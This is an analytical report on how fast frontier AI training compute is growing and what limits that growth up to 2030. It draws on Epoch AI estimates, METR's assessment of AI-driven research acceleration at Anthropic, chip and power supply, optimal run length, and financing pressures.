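Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months, so within eight months it would match a pretraining budget 100 times its size. After that, tripling post-training compute again would mean roughly tripling the compute for the whole run. GPT-6 would then probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and its successors without publishing their training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the prediction was right.

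The final training run, which produces the released model, is also a shrinking part of model development. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and training compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. It estimated that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and GPT-4.5 slightly less, so a run of that size would have taken no more than a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 total. Most of the rest went on experiments and other models. It is also unclear whether a large model's compute belongs in a small model's total if the large one generates the small one's training data.

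Kaplan goes further, arguing, according to 机器之心, that better algorithms have contributed so much that a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for their frontier-model laws, and the company has been asking for 10^25 FLOP. But a lower threshold would put more of Anthropic's own models under those laws, so the argument is not obviously self-serving.

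Training compute for the largest models and for the best models no longer follows a single trend. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year, while most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. A claim about "frontier" compute can therefore be true of the largest models but not of the best ones.

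### What the companies disclose

Neither trend can be followed with any confidence for the newest models. Most of the points on the standard chart of training compute are indirect estimates by Epoch AI. Bachler (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an article for Our World in Data, that these estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. His co-author Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the notable models are missing from the chart. The gaps are mostly at the frontier. Companies have not directly reported the compute of any leading model on Ritchie's timeline, and almost none of those from the past year has even a crude outside estimate.

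Errors of this size affect estimates of annual growth less over long periods, but they still matter. Suppose the training compute of the largest model of 2026 was estimated at 10^27 FLOP, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. Compute could then have grown by anywhere from 2.1 to 5.9 times a year since GPT-3, a range that includes Aschenbrenner's rate, Epoch AI's, and a marked slowdown.

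Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that, for one week in July, AI-driven research took about 12% of the company's research and development compute and safety work about 6%. These shares do not give the size of any training run. McCandlish's upper limit from December is more useful for estimating that, though it is not tied to any named model.

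Nobody can therefore show whether growth of four to five times a year continued through 2026 or ended. The public evidence runs to Grok 4 in July 2025 and fits the trend up to then. The few clues since then on balance suggest slower growth in final runs, but one undisclosed run on a cluster like Colossus 2 would be enough to restore the trend.

### Faster progress without faster growth in training compute

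Ben Garfinkel, writing for AI Impacts in 2018, read OpenAI's original chart as a possible reason to expect slower progress. If the advances since 2012 took 300,000 times more compute, each additional unit of compute had achieved less than people had assumed. And if progress depended on unsustainable growth in compute, it would slow when that growth slowed. The same objection applies to Aschenbrenner's forecast, which attributes half of the growth in effective compute to larger training runs.

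The record since 2024 fits this argument poorly. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. Final training runs did not grow faster over that period, and those of the best models seem to have grown more slowly than before.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing data on models, training compute and staff and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,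 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI itself.

The factor of two is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

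METR's finding about training compute also leaves open a role for the compute that goes into experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips to test their ideas. Once he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. One model he uses makes the pace of software progress proportional to

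(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, four times the research compute with unchanged labour speeds up progress by a factor of 1.9, nearly all of the speed-up METR found. Fourfold growth is realistic for Anthropic's total compute budget. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But that money also pays for serving customers, and the budget was already growing quickly before the acceleration, so the formula does not show how much of the speed-up came from compute.

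Garfinkel's objection still holds if it is about total compute instead of the final training run. Better algorithms come partly from experiments, so progress might slow if companies could no longer multiply their research compute every year, even if no single training run had hit a limit. For now, the leading developers can still increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

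## How long chips, power, time and money can sustain the growth

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, faster chips or longer training runs. Epoch AI measured all three from 2018 onwards for models that were among the ten largest at release. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a little over a quarter.

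The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, but the compute of these models grew 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to gaps in the data, since developers disclose different numbers for different models. Utilisation may also have improved by about 1.1-fold a year, but estimates of it exist for only 22 models.

### Spending and price-performance

Money gives another way to divide up the same growth:

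growth in compute = growth in training cost × growth in price-performance

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. In Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

This agrees with the fivefold annual growth in training compute, though the match is partly luck, because the compute figure starts in 2020 and the price-performance figure covers only 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI found that within those three years, price-performance improved by just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

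In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had estimated much slower cost growth, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They counted electricity and the value the hardware lost during the final training run, for 41 models released up to the end of 2023. Part of the gap between the estimates comes from Google's TPU chips, whose cost they had to estimate because Google did not sell them. Without the models trained on TPUs, costs grew 3.0-fold a year. The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of years and models.

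Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million. From that starting point, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027 if costs grew 2.4-fold a year, and nearly $5 billion if they grew 3.5-fold. Grok 4's estimated cost of roughly $500 million in July 2025 implies growth of about 3.0-fold a year since GPT-4, if the two estimates cover the same costs.

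Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of the hardware that trained GPT-4 at about $800 million, twenty times the cost of the run.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow by 2030, assuming developers were willing to pay for it.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
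| Power across many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Signal delay | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It found that power would most likely be the first constraint, followed by chips.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with a peak demand of 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

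27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW, or about 6 GW

One site might supply 1 to 5 GW, so a run of this size could need several sites working together. Epoch AI expected American data centres to have about 30 GW for AI by 2030, and guessed that the best-supplied company could put 26% of it, or 8 GW, into one run.

The same run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's central projection, 100 million would be available for the largest run, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100% a year. Production was limited by high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, rather than by the manufacture of the processors themselves.

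For data, Epoch AI used the "Chinchilla" rule, which says that a given amount of compute goes furthest with about 20 training tokens per parameter. The indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters:

6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP

Images, video and repeated passes through the data could raise the limit a great deal, but nobody knows how much a language model would learn from them, so this range spans more than three orders of magnitude. The range excludes synthetic data, which models generate.

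Signal delay sets a limit because some steps of training cannot happen at the same time. Chips process a batch of tokens in parallel, but they must update the parameters before starting the next batch. Within a batch, each layer needs the output of the one before. Epoch AI estimated a minimum of about 120 microseconds per layer and assumed batches of 60 million tokens. A nine-month run could then train a model of at most 700 trillion parameters on 14 quadrillion tokens. It would process 230 million batches at a tenth of a second each and use 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The table gives a range because slower connections between servers lower the FLOP limit and larger batches raise it.

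The figure of 2 × 10^29 is a central estimate, and the low ends of the power and data ranges fall well below it. It is also based on growth of four times a year from 2024. Grok 4 used more compute than that growth rate implied, so developers could now reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030 with growth of only 3.0 times a year. Growth of five times a year from Grok 4 would lead to about 3 × 10^30, which is above the top of the study's range for power. The study therefore offers little support for the idea that the current rate can last until 2030.

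### What 2025 and 2026 have tested

Chip production has so far stayed in the upper part of the study's range. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that packages most AI chips, could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Based on the midpoints of these estimates, capacity grew by about 160% in 2024 and 87% in 2025.

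Memory then became the scarcer part. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), four American chip designers used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and the shortage should last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers. The same four designers used only about 11% of the most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could still get more by outbidding phone and computer makers.

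The study's assumptions about the number and speed of chips together imply that annual sales of computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold per year. Since 2024, they have grown 2.5-fold per year.

The power capacity of data centres has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. The largest sites are now close to 1 GW, so at that pace one would reach 5 GW, the top of the study's range for 2030, in late 2028. Developers can also split a training run between clusters, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. This makes it more plausible that a run could draw on the power of several sites, though those two runs were far smaller than 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

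No known run has come near the limits on data or signal delay. Reinforcement learning may have made the data limit less important, because models now generate some of their own training data.

The price of electricity is unlikely to limit growth, since energy made up only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely. Getting enough power to the site is a bigger obstacle. In 2024, Epoch AI reported that new transmission lines took about 10 years to complete and that new power plants waited five years on average for a connection to the American grid. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, which is one reason developers generate power on site.

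Local opposition adds to the delays. Political Wire reported in November 2026 that American voters had sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, and CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. A developer that loses a vote can look for another town, so the votes do not cap the national supply of power, but the search adds to the roughly two years that a gigawatt site already takes to build.

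### How long a run can last

Longer runs will probably stop contributing to growth before more chips do. A developer that starts a run commits itself to the algorithms and chips of that day, while a rival that starts later can use better ones. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so a year's wait makes each dollar go about four times as far. For a run that lasts L years and has to finish on a fixed date, the result is proportional to

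L × (3 × 1.35)^(−L)

This is highest when L = 1 / ln 4.05, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's median estimate (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2 months).

By this formula, a twelve-month run achieves only 6% less than the best possible one, but a two-year run achieves 54% less. A developer could therefore go somewhat past nine months with little loss, but would have no good reason to go far past a year. Competition favors shorter runs, since a company that trains for a year may have no new model to sell in the meantime.

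The training time of the largest language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, it will reach the nine-month limit in about May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a one-year limit instead and estimates March 2029.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute to longer runs, which does not match a rate of 1.4-fold a year. If compute grows 4.8-fold and duration 1.4-fold, duration accounts for about a fifth:

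ln 1.4 / ln 4.8 ≈ 0.21

The third comes from the older sample that starts in 2018, where duration grew 1.53-fold a year and compute grew more slowly. The two sets of figures also imply different outcomes when runs stop getting longer.

| Basis | Compute growth per year | With run length fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest models since 2018, dividing by 1.53 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Largest language models since 2020, dividing by 1.4 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
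| The same, rescaling each run to one year | 4.8 | 3.2 (2.3–4.3) |
| Rate in November 2026, dividing by 1.4 | 5 | 3.6 |

The third row is a direct fit to the 19 models with known training times. Together with the other figures for language models, it suggests that growth would slow from about five times a year to between 3.2 and 3.6. Compute would then double about every seven months instead of every five. After four years of growth at 3.6 times a year, the largest run would use about a quarter of the compute it would have used at five.

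### A rising share of the world's chips

Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but their clusters are already growing faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in total capacity will fall towards 2.5-fold a year, because recent chips account for most of the total.

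Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth is slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. However, Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that the computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Suppose that the largest run used 1% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. That would be 160,000 H100-equivalents out of about 16 million in operation, slightly more than the best-documented runs of mid-2025 used. As long as runs keep getting longer, fivefold growth in compute needs 3.6 times the hardware each year. With supply growing 2.5-fold, the run's share rises to 6% by the end of 2030. If runs stop getting longer, the share has to double every year:

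1% → 2% → 4% → 8% → 16% → 32%

The 2024 study's best guess was that one developer could put 26% of all AI chips into a single run. The example exceeds that share in the second half of 2030.

A developer's total computing needs reach the limit sooner, because it also needs chips for experiments and customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. The total is 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million, so the five companies still had plenty of room to expand. But OpenAI quadrupled its capacity in both 2024 and 2025. If all five quadrupled theirs every year, they would need every AI chip in the world after about two years with supply growing 2.5-fold annually, or a little over three years with supply tripling.

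From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production, which depends on spending. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending at the largest cloud companies is growing about 70% a year. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so together they give 2.5-fold annual growth (1.7 × 1.49), the current rate for chip sales. For compute to grow fourfold a year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop, since even constant spending would add more chips, and better ones, each year.

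### Whether investors will keep paying

Carey and CSET had expected cost to end the much faster growth of OpenAI's trend, and whether cost will limit the present, slower growth is also disputed. The 2024 study suggested that investors might accept much larger runs if a model like GPT-5 earned over $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI has probably earned more than that in the year since GPT-5 came out, but from all its products combined. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, report that its annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025, the month of GPT-5's release, to over $40 billion a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached an annualised $105 billion by then. If OpenAI's revenue grew at a constant percentage rate between its two figures, it earned about $24 billion over the year.

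Anthropic's latest filing for its planned share offering offers evidence for both sides of the dispute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the company went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, however, it would be 4.7 times as high after a year, slightly outpacing the fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's compute spending.

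The filing also lists $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that this total excludes an estimated $150 to $175 billion in compute payments. These contracts give suppliers a reason to build. But the stated total equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can meet its commitments only if it keeps growing quickly.

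Cloud companies face a similar problem. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings. Reuters reported in late November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. It also reported a Bank of England warning that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. AI shares had already fallen sharply. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November, and 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November.

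In August, before the fall, Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. That still looks right for the next year or so, because the sites that will open in 2027 are already under construction. The risk is greater for later sites. A 1 GW data centre costs about $38 billion up front, so the 6 GW needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, according to the 2024 study, would cost around $230 billion at today's prices. If lenders pull back in 2027, the effect on training runs would probably show from about 2029.

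Developers may also slow down by choice. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing their reinforcement-learning training to improve safety, and that some industry researchers and leaders want AI development as a whole to slow down soon.
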